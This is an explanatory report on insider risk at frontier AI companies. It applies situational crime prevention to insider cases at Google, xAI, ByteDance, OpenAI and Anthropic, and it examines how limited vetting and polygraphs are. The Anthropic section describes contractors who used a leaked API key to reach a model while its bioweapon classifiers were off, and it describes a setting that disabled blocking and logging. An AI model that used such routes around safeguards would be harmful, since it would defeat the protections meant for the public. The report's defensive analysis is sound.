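# Reducing opportunity rather than relying on loyalty: insider risk at AI companies

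## What does reducing opportunity mean, and how does it differ from relying on loyalty?

Insider risk is the chance that someone with authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or information will use that access to cause harm, on purpose or under pressure from others. These insiders can be contractors as well as employees. Any organisation that holds something valuable runs this risk, but frontier AI companies, which train the most capable AI models, hold an asset that is unusually easy to copy. That asset is a trained model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights can be copied without the great deal of computing and expert labour needed to produce them. Someone who holds a copy can run the model on other machines, outside the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor that use, suspend an account or recall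 the file. The company may not notice the loss, because the original stays where it was.

Insiders can also do damage without stealing a model's weights. A leak passes on knowledge rather than the model itself, such as a training method, an unpublished result or a product plan. Sabotage damages or secretly alters the company's work, such as its training data or safety tests. Misuse of internal access means using a powerful model that the company runs in-house for purposes the company never approved. A thief has to get stolen weights out of the company's computers, whereas someone can carry out a research idea in their head, and a saboteur may not need to take anything.

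A company can respond to insider risk in two broad ways. It can rely on loyalty, using vetting (checks on a person's background, conduct and ties, before hiring or during employment), decent treatment and a shared sense of purpose to try to build a staff who will not betray it. Or it can reduce opportunity, accepting that it will sometimes misjudge people and arranging the work so that a disloyal person can do little harm unnoticed. Relying on loyalty means predicting how each person will behave and hoping the prediction stays true for years. Reducing opportunity requires no such prediction, because the same limits apply to everyone with access. That is its main advantage, but most of its drawbacks have the same source, since the limits also restrict the great majority who would never abuse their access.

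### From criminals to settings

The theory of opportunity reduction comes from criminology, where it is called situational crime prevention. It means preventing specific crimes by changing the setting in which they happen rather than the people who might commit them. Ronald Clarke, its leading theorist, traces it in *Situational Crime Prevention* (1997) to the British government's Home Office Research Unit, which studied whether correctional treatment reformed offenders in the 1960s and 1970s. The findings helped to end official faith in rehabilitation. They also showed that whether a youth absconded or reoffended while living in a probation hostel or training school seemed to depend more on how the institution was run than on the youth's personality or background. The researchers reasoned that if an institution could remove opportunities for misconduct, the same approach might work for everyday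 crime. Hartshorne and May's experiments from 1928 had similarly found that children's dishonesty varied with the level of supervision.

Clarke argued that other criminologists had confused the question of why some people become criminals with the question of why crimes happen. A crime needs both a willing offender and an opportunity, meaning the features of a setting that make an offence feasible, safe, rewarding or easy to justify. He also rejected a hard line between criminals and everybody else. Everyone has some probability of offending, depending on their circumstances, and many people who would never rob a stranger would take small items from an employer. Vetting sorts people into acceptable and unacceptable risks. If Clarke is right, that sorting can be accurate at hiring and still miss an employee whose circumstances later change.

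Routine activity theory, which Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson published in 1979, supports this approach. It holds that a predatory crime requires a likely offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian at the same place and time. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, counts locks and other security devices as guardians. Cohen and Felson left motives aside and looked at how daily life brings the three elements together. They argued that changes in routine could largely explain the rise in American residential burglary between 1960 and 1970, even without an increase in the number of thieves, because more homes stood empty during the day and televisions had become easier to carry. By the same logic, an AI company that lets more staff reach its model weights from more machines raises its risk even if its workforce is as honest as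 before.

The other support is the rational choice perspective, which Clarke developed with Derek Cornish. It treats crime as purposive behaviour in which offenders seek commonplace things such as money, status or excitement, and weigh effort, risk and reward, often hastily and with poor information. Cornish and Clarke separate "involvement" decisions, about whether to take up a kind of crime, continue it or stop, from "event" decisions, about one particular act. Involvement decisions stretch over long periods, while event decisions are usually quicker and depend largely on the immediate situation. The two approaches to insiders differ in fairly exactly this way, because efforts to build loyalty try to influence involvement decisions and opportunity reduction works on event decisions.

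### Five strategies and 25 techniques

The first edition of Clarke's book listed twelve techniques, all of which raised the effort or risk of crime or lowered its rewards. The 1997 edition added four that "remove excuses". Cornish and Clarke (2003), in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, extended the list to 25, with five techniques under each of five strategies. The techniques and everyday examples in the table below come from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*. For each strategy, the table also gives one measure that an AI company could adopt.

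| Strategy | Techniques | Everyday example | Measure at an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the effort | Harden targets; control access; screen exits; deflect offenders; control tools and weapons | Baggage screening | Egress limit: a cap on how fast data can leave a protected computing environment |
| Raise the risk | Extend guardianship; assist natural surveillance; reduce anonymity; use place managers; strengthen formal surveillance | Two clerks in a convenience store | Two-party approval: a second person must agree before a sensitive action goes ahead |
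| Reduce the reward | Conceal targets; remove targets; identify property; disrupt markets; deny benefits | Ink tags on merchandise | Encryption that makes a copied file useless to anyone without the key |
| Reduce provocation | Reduce frustration and stress; avoid disputes; reduce emotional arousal; neutralise peer pressure; discourage imitation | Efficient queues and polite service | A grievance process that gives staff a prompt answer |
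| Remove excuses | Set rules; post instructions; alert conscience; assist compliance; control drugs and alcohol | Signatures on customs declarations | A short written rule on what staff may share, with a quick way to ask |

("Place managers" are people whose ordinary work gives them oversight of a spot, as a shop clerk has of a shop.)

The column on provocation was added after Richard Wortley objected that the earlier lists were based on the assumption that offenders arrive already motivated. He argued that settings can also supply the motive, through frustration, invasions of privacy or pressure from a group or a boss. Cornish and Clarke partly agreed, and described three ideal types of offender. A "predatory" offender arrives ready to offend and is not moved by moral appeals, so only more effort, more risk or less reward has much chance of stopping him. A "mundane" offender is basically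 law-abiding, has a stake in society, and needs an excuse for the ambiguous offences he commits, so rules and reminders may be enough. A "provoked" offender would not have acted without pressure from the situation. An employee who copies weights for a paying buyer looks like the predatory type. A researcher who takes old notes to a new job, reasoning that she wrote them, is closer to the mundane type.

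Cornish and Clarke thought it safest to plan for the predator. They believed that reducing provocations helps mainly where irritants accumulate and people cannot get away from them. Their leading examples were prisons and similar closed environments, but they also mentioned a lack of participatory management. A job that someone goes to every day for years plainly shares some of these conditions. They also conceded to Wortley that obtrusive controls can sometimes backfire and add to the pressure to offend, which is directly relevant to employers.

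### Crime scripts, and why "insider threat" is too broad

Clarke's definition of situational prevention requires measures aimed at "highly specific forms of crime". He illustrates why with Poyner and Webb's study of domestic burglary in a British city. Burglars who wanted cash or jewellery mostly went on foot to older houses near the centre. Burglars who wanted televisions and video recorders drove to newer suburbs, because they needed a car close to the house but not so close that it drew attention. For the inner city, Poyner and Webb recommended better security and surveillance at the point of entry. For the suburbs, they recommended making roads and parking places easier to watch. A single anti-burglary policy would have served at least one of these areas badly.

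"Insider threat" covers more varied acts than "burglary" does. An egress limit can slow someone copying model weights, because the files are large. It does nothing to stop a researcher from describing a training method over dinner, or someone from using an internal model for a private scheme that moves little data. A company can't tell whether it is "protected against insiders" until it specifies which acts it means.

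To get specific, an analyst can write a crime script, a step-by-step account of what an offender must do before, during and after an offence. Cornish (1994), in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention*, borrowed the idea from cognitive science, where a script is the knowledge of a routine, such as entering a restaurant, waiting for a table, ordering, eating, paying and leaving. Early steps make the later ones possible, so a failure anywhere can stop the sequence. Cornish's template, the "universal script", runs from preparation and entry, through the conditions and supporting actions that the crime requires, to the main act, its aftermath and the exit. The analyst fills in each stage for one offence, then looks for a measure that would make that stage fail. In a car-theft script that the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing takes from Cornish, the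 measures include an immobiliser against starting the engine, an attendant or barrier against driving out of the car park, and a tracking system against the joyride afterwards.

Working through every stage guards against the common bias of studying only the part of a crime that one's own job deals with. Cornish suggested that police may know more about how thieves disguise stolen cars than about facts that would help prevent the thefts. He also advised analysts to build scripts from individual real cases and warned against generalising early. Even within car theft, the type of vehicle a thief wants can change both the method and the remedy.

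*Rewriting the Script*, a later review, found the method's foundation, borrowed from cognitive science, "rather unclear" and too narrow for the research that now uses it. Whitty, Ruddy and colleagues (2024), in *The prince of insiders*, concluded that insiders who steal intellectual property follow multiple, non-linear pathways. A single linear script for each offence will therefore miss some routes. They do recommend that organisations look for sequences of events rather than isolated anomalies, which is consistent with using scripts.

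### From burglary to employee computer crime

Criminologists built these tools for streets, shops and car parks. Willison (2006), in *Understanding the Perpetration of Employee Computer Crime in the Organisational Context*, applied them to office computers. His worked example is a fraud at a British local council, which he took from a 1998 Audit Commission report. An employee waited until colleagues had left the office, used the computers they had failed to lock, set up a false customer account and authorised fictitious invoices, for a total of £15,000. Willison broke this into the stages of the universal script and put controls against them:

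- Getting the job: screening of applicants.
- Waiting for an empty office: staggered breaks, and signing in and out.
- Using a colleague's machine: automatic time-outs and fingerprint checks.
- Opening the programmes: separate passwords.
- Creating the false account: sign-off by two people.
- Authorising the invoices: audits of computer logs and monitoring of budgets.

Nothing in the account suggests that the thief's colleagues were disloyal, but they were careless about locking their screens, which gave him the opportunity to steal. His colleagues' loyalty was not enough to protect the council.

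Some stages of Willison's script have no control against them. The most revealing is entry, which has none because the employee was supposed to be there. Willison uses Felson's term "specialized access crimes" for offences that only people with legitimate access can commit. He distinguishes people who apply for a job intending to offend from those who join honestly and turn later, after a grievance, an addiction or the breakdown of a marriage. His script assumes the first kind, which is why it starts with screening. A check at hiring would find little on an employee who turns later, so preventing that person's offence depends on the controls further down the list.

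Willison also sorted the safeguards in an international information-security standard under the 25 headings. He easily found safeguards that increase effort and risk, but none for four of the five headings on reducing provocation or for the heading on disrupting markets. He saw these gaps as places to look for new ideas, though he doubted that every heading would suit an office. The evidence is thin, since the script rests on a published account of one fraud and on Willison's own judgement about which controls fit. He did not test whether those controls would have stopped the fraud, and he left the question of whether security staff could build such scripts to future research.

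Padayachee (2015), in *A Framework of Opportunity-Reducing Techniques to Mitigate the Insider Threat*, started from a larger base of cases. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had analysed more than 700 real insider incidents and distilled 19 best practices from them. Padayachee matched these against 24 of the techniques, leaving out the control of drugs and alcohol. All 19 found a place. Of the 19 practices, 32% raised effort, 26% raised risk, 21% reduced provocation, 16% removed excuses and only 11% reduced rewards. (The shares exceed 100% in total because secure backup counts under two strategies.)

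Padayachee infers from the complete match that applying situational crime prevention is itself an example of best practice. This reading is generous, because the headings are broad enough to cover almost any security measure. A full match is therefore little evidence that the measures reduce harm, and Padayachee left evaluation of the framework to later work. The four techniques with no counterpart in the published practices are more informative: concealing targets, removing targets, disrupting markets and using place managers (where Padayachee put multiparty controls). The list of practices drew on 700 cases but did not include two-party approval or any practice for concealing valuable material or clearing it from view. It did include strict access controls and steps against unauthorised removal of data. The lack of a two-party rule looks serious for an asset like model weights, because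 a single successful copy can be the whole loss.

### What loyalty can do that controls cannot

One argument for relying on loyalty is that most employees are honest, yet controls designed for the rare thief restrict all of them every day. People who train and repair a model also need some access to it. The standard advice is "least privilege", which means giving each person only the access their current task requires, but Padayachee notes that changing responsibilities limit how well organisations can enforce it. Research jobs change faster than most. Research also depends on people showing one another unfinished work and asking about problems that are not officially theirs, so a rule that prevents leaks between two teams may also prevent a conversation that would have solved one team's problem.

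Some theory also supports relying on loyalty. According to Willison, Lee and colleagues argued that stronger bonds between staff and employer, which they called organisational trust, could weaken people's intentions to abuse computers. Weaker intentions don't necessarily mean less abuse, but the link is plausible. *Malicious insider threats in cybersecurity* (2025) gives self-justification a pivotal part in forming malicious intent. It also links Machiavellianism, a disposition to manipulate others, to how people perceive their circumstances. Two employees with identical permissions may therefore not see the same opportunity.

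Reducing opportunity also faces a long-standing objection, which Clarke (1980) set out in *Situational crime prevention* when the approach was new. The objection is that barriers merely suppress an impulse that will come out on another occasion, perhaps in a more harmful form. Criminologists call this shift displacement. The opposite effect is when offending also falls beyond the targets that a measure directly protects, which they call diffusion of benefits.

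In practice the two approaches overlap, and the situational literature includes much that a manager would call loyalty. Willison lists personnel screening among the 25 techniques, as a way of deflecting offenders. He also quotes Wortley's suggestion that share schemes and attention to job dissatisfaction make it harder for employees to tell themselves that the company deserves what it gets. Felson later added to routine activity theory an "intimate handler", someone who knows a likely offender well enough to hold them back. Reducing opportunity also depends on loyalty. Two-party approval achieves nothing if the second person approves whatever a friend asks for, so it needs colleagues who care enough to refuse.

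A company can vet the people to whom it gives the widest access, treat them well, and still not let any of them move the model weights alone. How much it should rely on restrictions and how much on loyalty depends on the offence. Weights are files, and a company has many ways to restrict where files go. It has far fewer ways to restrict the spread of a research idea that several hundred people already know, so it has to rely more on their goodwill.

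## What have insiders at AI companies done, and what made it possible?

The publicly known cases at AI companies range from copying files to hiding a recorder in a meeting room. Only one has led to a criminal conviction, and the rest are allegations or companies' own accounts of incidents. Some of the people were authorized to access the material they took, while others had a badge or login that got them close to something they had no permission to use.

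### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to develop software for its supercomputing data centres. The job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware, the software platform and the AI models that ran on them, according to the Department of Justice.

According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential information from Google's network to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The trade secrets covered Google's custom AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. He took knowledge of how to build the machines that train a model, rather than a trained model. Around June 2022 he was discussing becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was founding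 his own company in China. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

For about a year, Google's systems allowed an employee, Ding, to send confidential files to an account that he controlled. He took some trouble to disguise the files, according to Vumetric's *Google engineer caught stealing AI tech secrets for Chinese firms* (2024), but the trial judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. A careful professional could probably have done at least as well.

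Google eventually detected unauthorised transfers, and prosecutors say Ding lied to the company's investigator about them. He resigned on 26 December 2023. Three days later, Google officials learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese company, according to Fortune's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024). They then reviewed surveillance footage and saw another employee scanning Ding's badge at his office on days when Ding was in China, which falsified the company's record of who was in the building. The employee told Google that Ding had requested this, according to the indictment quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*.

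In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). The theft convictions stand, and each carried a maximum of ten years. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one year minus a day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The sentence came more than four years after the first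 upload, and a penalty that slow and uncertain may do little to deter someone who decides in haste.

### xAI's suit against Xuechen Li

Xuechen Li joined xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers. His access and responsibilities covered its whole technology stack, according to court documents quoted in PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology* (2025).

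xAI alleges that on 25 July 2025 Li copied confidential material to his own storage. The accusation covers the company's "entire code base", as Bloomberg Law reported in *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). The alleged timing is the most useful part of the case for anyone designing controls. Li received cash from share sales on 23 and 25 July, copied the files on the second of those days and resigned three days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI that was due to start on 19 August. Many employers tighten access when someone gives notice. If xAI's dates are right, a control of that kind would have started three days too late.

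By xAI's account, Li could reach almost everything and could move it to devices and accounts that the company did not control. Wide access is hard to avoid in a team of 20, because everybody repairs everything. It is also easy to leave in place as the team grows, because taking permissions away from an early engineer is awkward and brings no visible reward. The share sales also show a limit of Wortley's suggestion about share schemes, since shares can discourage theft only while the employee holds them.

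xAI says it discovered the copying on 11 August during a routine review of security software logs, 17 days after it happened and two weeks after Li had resigned. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* adds that, according to the complaint, he confessed in meetings on 14 and 15 August and in a handwritten note. So the company's software had recorded the evidence, but nobody acted on it until he had gone.

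xAI's *Complaint* (2025), filed on 28 August, accuses Li of breach of contract, misappropriation of trade secrets, unlawful access to computer data and fraud. Five days later, Judge Rita Lin issued the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025). It required Li to hand over his personal devices and online accounts for up to 14 days so that examiners could find and delete xAI's information. It also barred him from generative AI work at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed the deletion. The order is provisional and does not decide whether Li did what xAI alleges. It shows how intrusive recovery becomes once files have left a company, because the search has to cover a person's phones, email and cloud storage, and it still can't reach a copy that nobody knows about.

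At the hearing, Li's lawyer raised the possibility of a criminal case and Li's right not to incriminate himself. xAI also brought a separate suit against OpenAI, which Lin dismissed on 15 June 2026. She ruled that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take anything, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). The law firm Beck Reed Riden, in *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, notes that xAI never alleged that OpenAI received or incorporated the material. It adds that even a stronger case would have faced the harder problem of proving that a particular stolen file or method had shaped anything inside a frontier model. The dismissal did not decide xAI's claims against Li himself.

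### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with model training. He had worked on its commercial technology team, and the training was for one of the team's research projects. Online posts had claimed that the sabotage affected 8,000 processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance said that those figures were greatly exaggerated and that neither its commercial products nor its main large language models were affected.

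The company published little about how the intern did it or how colleagues traced it to him. According to Chinese press reports of an internal notice, he tampered with code over June and July 2024 because of a grievance about how computing resources were shared. If the reports are accurate, an intern could alter code that his colleagues' training runs depended on, apparently for weeks. The alleged motive would also make him a "provoked" offender in Cornish and Clarke's terms. In that case, allocating processors more fairly would count as a security measure.

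Press reports in November 2024 said that ByteDance was suing him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). He reportedly denied responsibility, and the outcome is unclear. By ByteDance's account, nothing left the company, so an egress limit would not have helped. This sort of sabotage is also hard to recognise, because training runs often fail for innocent reasons and engineers usually look for a bug before they suspect a colleague.

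### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

OpenAI employed Abdulrahman Alfozan as an engineer from July 2025. He had no authority to enter its executive conference room in San Francisco or attend meetings there, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device behind the room's television. The company concluded that somebody had installed it about two days earlier, and found its contents encrypted. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan put it there. Meetings in that room often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with government. The alleged target was therefore senior people's conversations, which restrictions on files cannot protect.

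*FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the room had no security camera when the device was placed there. Any controls meant to keep unauthorised staff out do not seem to have been enough. Prosecutors also say that Alfozan repeatedly used an internal productivity tool to ask about building addresses and about meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars. In a crime script, this would be the preparation stage. Any employee organising a meeting might ask one of these questions, so a control at that stage would have to detect the pattern across many queries.

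The investigation moved quickly once the device was found. OpenAI says it used its own AI models to work out what the device was and who had planted it. Cameras elsewhere in the offices had recorded Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times in September. The company then added a camera to the room, and the FBI says this camera filmed him entering and checking behind the television. Prosecutors say staff also opened a bag left unattended in another room and found a second, similar recorder along with his wallet and identification.

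Federal agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. He has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison, and his trial is scheduled to begin on 20 January 2027, according to Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026). A magistrate judge ruled on 24 November that he could leave jail on a $1 million bond, over prosecutors' objection that he might flee. In the motion for release, his lawyer argued that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the lawyer had wrongly assumed their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which cites CNBC's reporting.

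OpenAI says it has no indication that the charged engineer improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage, though they say he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. In the material they had released by mid-October, they alleged no motive and no direction by a foreign government (Constantin, 2026, *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*).

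### What OpenAI's staff had warned about

Some former OpenAI employees were not surprised by the news. Five people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022 (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). They said that employees took their concerns to senior leaders and the board, and that some concluded management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic.

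Their most specific complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository, where anybody with access could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may have deterred some would-be thieves, an accidental form of "conceal targets", one of the 25 techniques. That protection is weakening because an AI agent can now search that much material for anyone who asks. A company that has never changed its permissions may therefore be giving its staff more opportunity to steal than it did three years ago.

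OpenAI disputes part of this account, saying that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository contains neither all of its code nor its model weights. A spokesperson said that its recent actions showed the security programme "doing its job". One of Reuters' sources also said that in August 2026, before anyone found the recorder, an executive had moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure. The sources are anonymous, and people who have left a company may resent it. But the reassignment, if it happened on that scale, suggests that management had also come to see a serious gap. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, offered a reason for the delay, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

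The warnings concern a different weakness from the one prosecutors describe in the recorder case. Nobody has alleged that Alfozan exploited the shared repository, and splitting it up would not have kept a recorder out of a meeting room. But both the warnings and the case involve an organisation that gave trusted staff wide freedom to look around.

### Anthropic's contractors

Two incidents at Anthropic involved people who did not work for it directly. Both took place on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers to produce training data. Anthropic disclosed both incidents in a Risk Report published on 14 August 2026, and the details here come from The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

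In the first, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential for sending requests to a model. They used it to run models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, which was running without the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. The route stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was reachable for about two. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip in April 2026, contained it within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. Anthropic says that nobody took model weights, reached customer data or breached its core networks.

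The response was commendably fast, but the weeks before it matter more for prevention. Anthropic's own monitoring did not raise the alarm, and the access might have continued without the tip. The case is also the clearest known example of people misusing a powerful model without stealing it. The contractors did not need a copy of the weights because a working credential let them use the model while Anthropic paid for the computing.

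The second incident was far larger and may have involved no offence. From May 2025 to April 2026, the blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on any traffic through the feedback platforms. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so flagged conversations never reached a reviewer.

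Outside vendors had vetted these 50,000 people. Anthropic wrote that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors" (CB-1 is the less demanding of its categories for chemical and biological threats), and that before April 2026 a threat actor could probably have got a job at one of them. Anthropic had therefore relied on vendors to check whether these people could be trusted, while accidentally removing the control that limited what they could do. Its previous Risk Report, from February 2026, had not treated the feedback platforms as a source of risk, so nobody was comparing the vetting with the access.

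Anthropic then had its model Claude Sonnet 5 examine every message people had sent during the eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations containing information that might have both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

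Of these cases, this one comes closest to a natural experiment on trust. Tens of thousands of lightly screened people had an unguarded opportunity for most of a year, and as far as Anthropic can tell, almost nobody abused it. That supports the view that most people with access are honest, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because contractors had little reason to know that the filters were off. The result also depends on how well one model could recognise a cautious attempt among 133 million exchanges. Anthropic concluded that the lapse was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but that it was now more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about.

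### Access, gaps and discovery compared

| Case | Access | Gap in the setting | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google (convicted of theft, appealing) | Authorised access to secrets about AI chips and data centres | Uploads to a personal account continued for about a year; a colleague could scan his badge | Google detected transfers, then learned of his role at a Beijing investor conference |
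| Li, xAI (civil allegations) | Almost the whole technology stack | Wide access, and a way to copy files to personal storage | Routine log review, two weeks after he resigned |
| ByteDance intern (allegations, reportedly denied) | Code used in his team's training runs | A junior employee could apparently alter that code for weeks | ByteDance has published little about this |
| Alfozan, OpenAI (charged, pleaded not guilty) | The offices, but not the executive conference room | No camera in the room; internal tools answered questions about rooms and calendars | Staff found the device |
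| Contractors with an API key, Anthropic (company's account) | A vendor's feedback platform | A flaw exposed a credential for other models | Outside tip, after several weeks |
| Contractors without filters, Anthropic (no clear misuse found) | Models on the feedback platforms | One setting disabled both blocking and logging for eleven months | Anthropic's account does not make clear what prompted the discovery |

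The time to discovery varies widely. OpenAI's staff found the recorder after about two days and xAI noticed the alleged copying after 17, but Google learned of Ding's outside work about 19 months after his first upload. Someone may come across a recorder left at the scene, whereas a copied document leaves only a log entry that somebody has to read. Chance also played a large part, since Ding spoke at a public event and somebody outside Anthropic chose to send a tip.

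In all six cases, the people involved already had inside access through a job or a contract, like the thief in Willison's council fraud. The controls the companies lacked were mostly at a later stage, when someone takes a file out, changes a colleague's code or enters a room they have no reason to be in.

### What so few cases cannot show

Six cases are weak evidence of how common insider offences are. They became public because someone noticed the conduct and then a company sued, a prosecutor brought charges or a firm chose to disclose it. An employer that catches a leaker can instead dismiss them quietly and avoid embarrassment in front of investors. So the sample over-represents people who made mistakes and companies that had a reason to go public.

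The known cases don't show how many offences never become public. Five involve a proven or alleged offence. If the public hears of one offence in two, that implies about ten in all, but if it hears of one in fifty, the total is about 250. Calculating a rate of offending would also require knowing how many people have access, and at Anthropic that number changes by about 50,000 depending on whether it includes contractors.

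Prosecutors' priorities probably skew the sample further. Both American criminal cases involve foreign nationals, and officials presented both as matters of national security. Yet Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government, and Alfozan faces no espionage charge. A domestic employee who takes research to a rival is more likely to face a civil suit, if caught. These two prosecutions therefore don't show that foreign ties are the main source of insider risk.

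None of these cases establishes that an insider has stolen a frontier model's weights. The trade secrets in Ding's case concerned hardware and software, xAI's allegations centre on code and confidential files, and OpenAI and Anthropic both say they have seen no sign of weights leaving in their incidents. The cases also can't show whether any lab has lost weights without noticing. Weights are a much larger file than two thousand pages of documents, so a transfer should be easier to spot, provided that the company measures what leaves its network and somebody checks the figures before the employee has left.

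## How much protection do vetting and trust give?

Better vetting might have kept out some of the people in those six cases. How much it helps in general depends on how well it separates dishonest applicants from honest ones, and on how many insiders were dishonest when they applied.

### What vetting consists of

Employers usually start by verifying applicants' identities, degrees and past jobs, and often check for criminal records next. For more sensitive posts, investigators may look at finances, because heavy debt can make a bribe attractive and unexplained wealth may mean the person has already taken one. They may also ask about foreign ties, such as relatives abroad or contact with foreign officials, which another state could use to pressure the person or appeal to their loyalty.

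A security clearance is a government's formal decision that someone may see classified information. In the United States, a 1995 executive order limits clearances to citizens whose history shows loyalty, honesty, sound judgement and freedom from conflicting allegiances. In *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, Eric Lang of PERSEREC, the US Defense Department's personnel security research centre, writes that officials and researchers have struggled ever since to find valid and fair ways to assess qualities like "trustworthiness" and "character".

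Some agencies add a polygraph test. An examiner asks questions while a machine records heart rate and other bodily responses, and infers from the charts whether the person is lying. Continuous evaluation, also called continuous vetting, extends the checks past hiring by using new arrest, travel, financial and social media records.

### Rare offenders and false alarms

Suppose 5 of a company's 5,000 staff are malicious insiders. The company screens everyone with a test that catches 80% of malicious people and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, which would be impressive accuracy for any test of character. The test flags 4 of the 5 malicious insiders and about 250 of the 4,995 honest staff, so each of the roughly 254 people flagged has about a 1.6% chance of being malicious.

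More generally, let *p* be the share of staff who are malicious, *s* the share of malicious staff that the screen catches, and *f* the share of honest staff that it wrongly flags. The chance that a flagged person is malicious is then

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

In the example *p* is 0.001, so there are 999 honest people for every malicious one, and even a small *f* means that many honest people are flagged. Even a screen that caught all five malicious people would raise the chance that a flagged person is malicious only to about 2%. For half of the flagged people to be malicious, *f* would have to fall from 5% to about 0.08%. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, because the result depends heavily on how common malicious people are.

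If a second check on the flagged people were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, it would leave about 3 malicious people and 12 or 13 honest ones, a list short enough to investigate properly. But similar checks tend to make the same mistakes. If having relatives abroad gets an honest employee flagged by the first check, it will probably get them flagged by the second.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives a similar example in which 10,000 government staff, including 10 spies, take a polygraph test. It assumes an accuracy index of 0.90 (0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect), which is higher than the research supported. The examiner can choose how suspicious a chart must look for someone to fail, and the table shows the expected results for two choices.

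| Threshold | Spies who fail | Honest people who fail | Spies who pass | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Set to avoid false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 | 5% |

With the stricter threshold, the test classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly but still lets eight of the ten spies through. That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because a test that passed everybody would be right 99.9% of the time.

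The polygraph is probably less accurate in real screening than in the example. All 57 studies that the council used to measure accuracy concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, where the examiner and the person being tested both know what a truthful answer would be. Screening has to rely on vague questions about a whole career. Some people can also learn to control the responses that the machine records, at least in the laboratory, and a foreign intelligence service has a strong incentive to teach them. The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to rely on for screening federal employees. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) notes that Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed his polygraph tests.

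### What background records can predict

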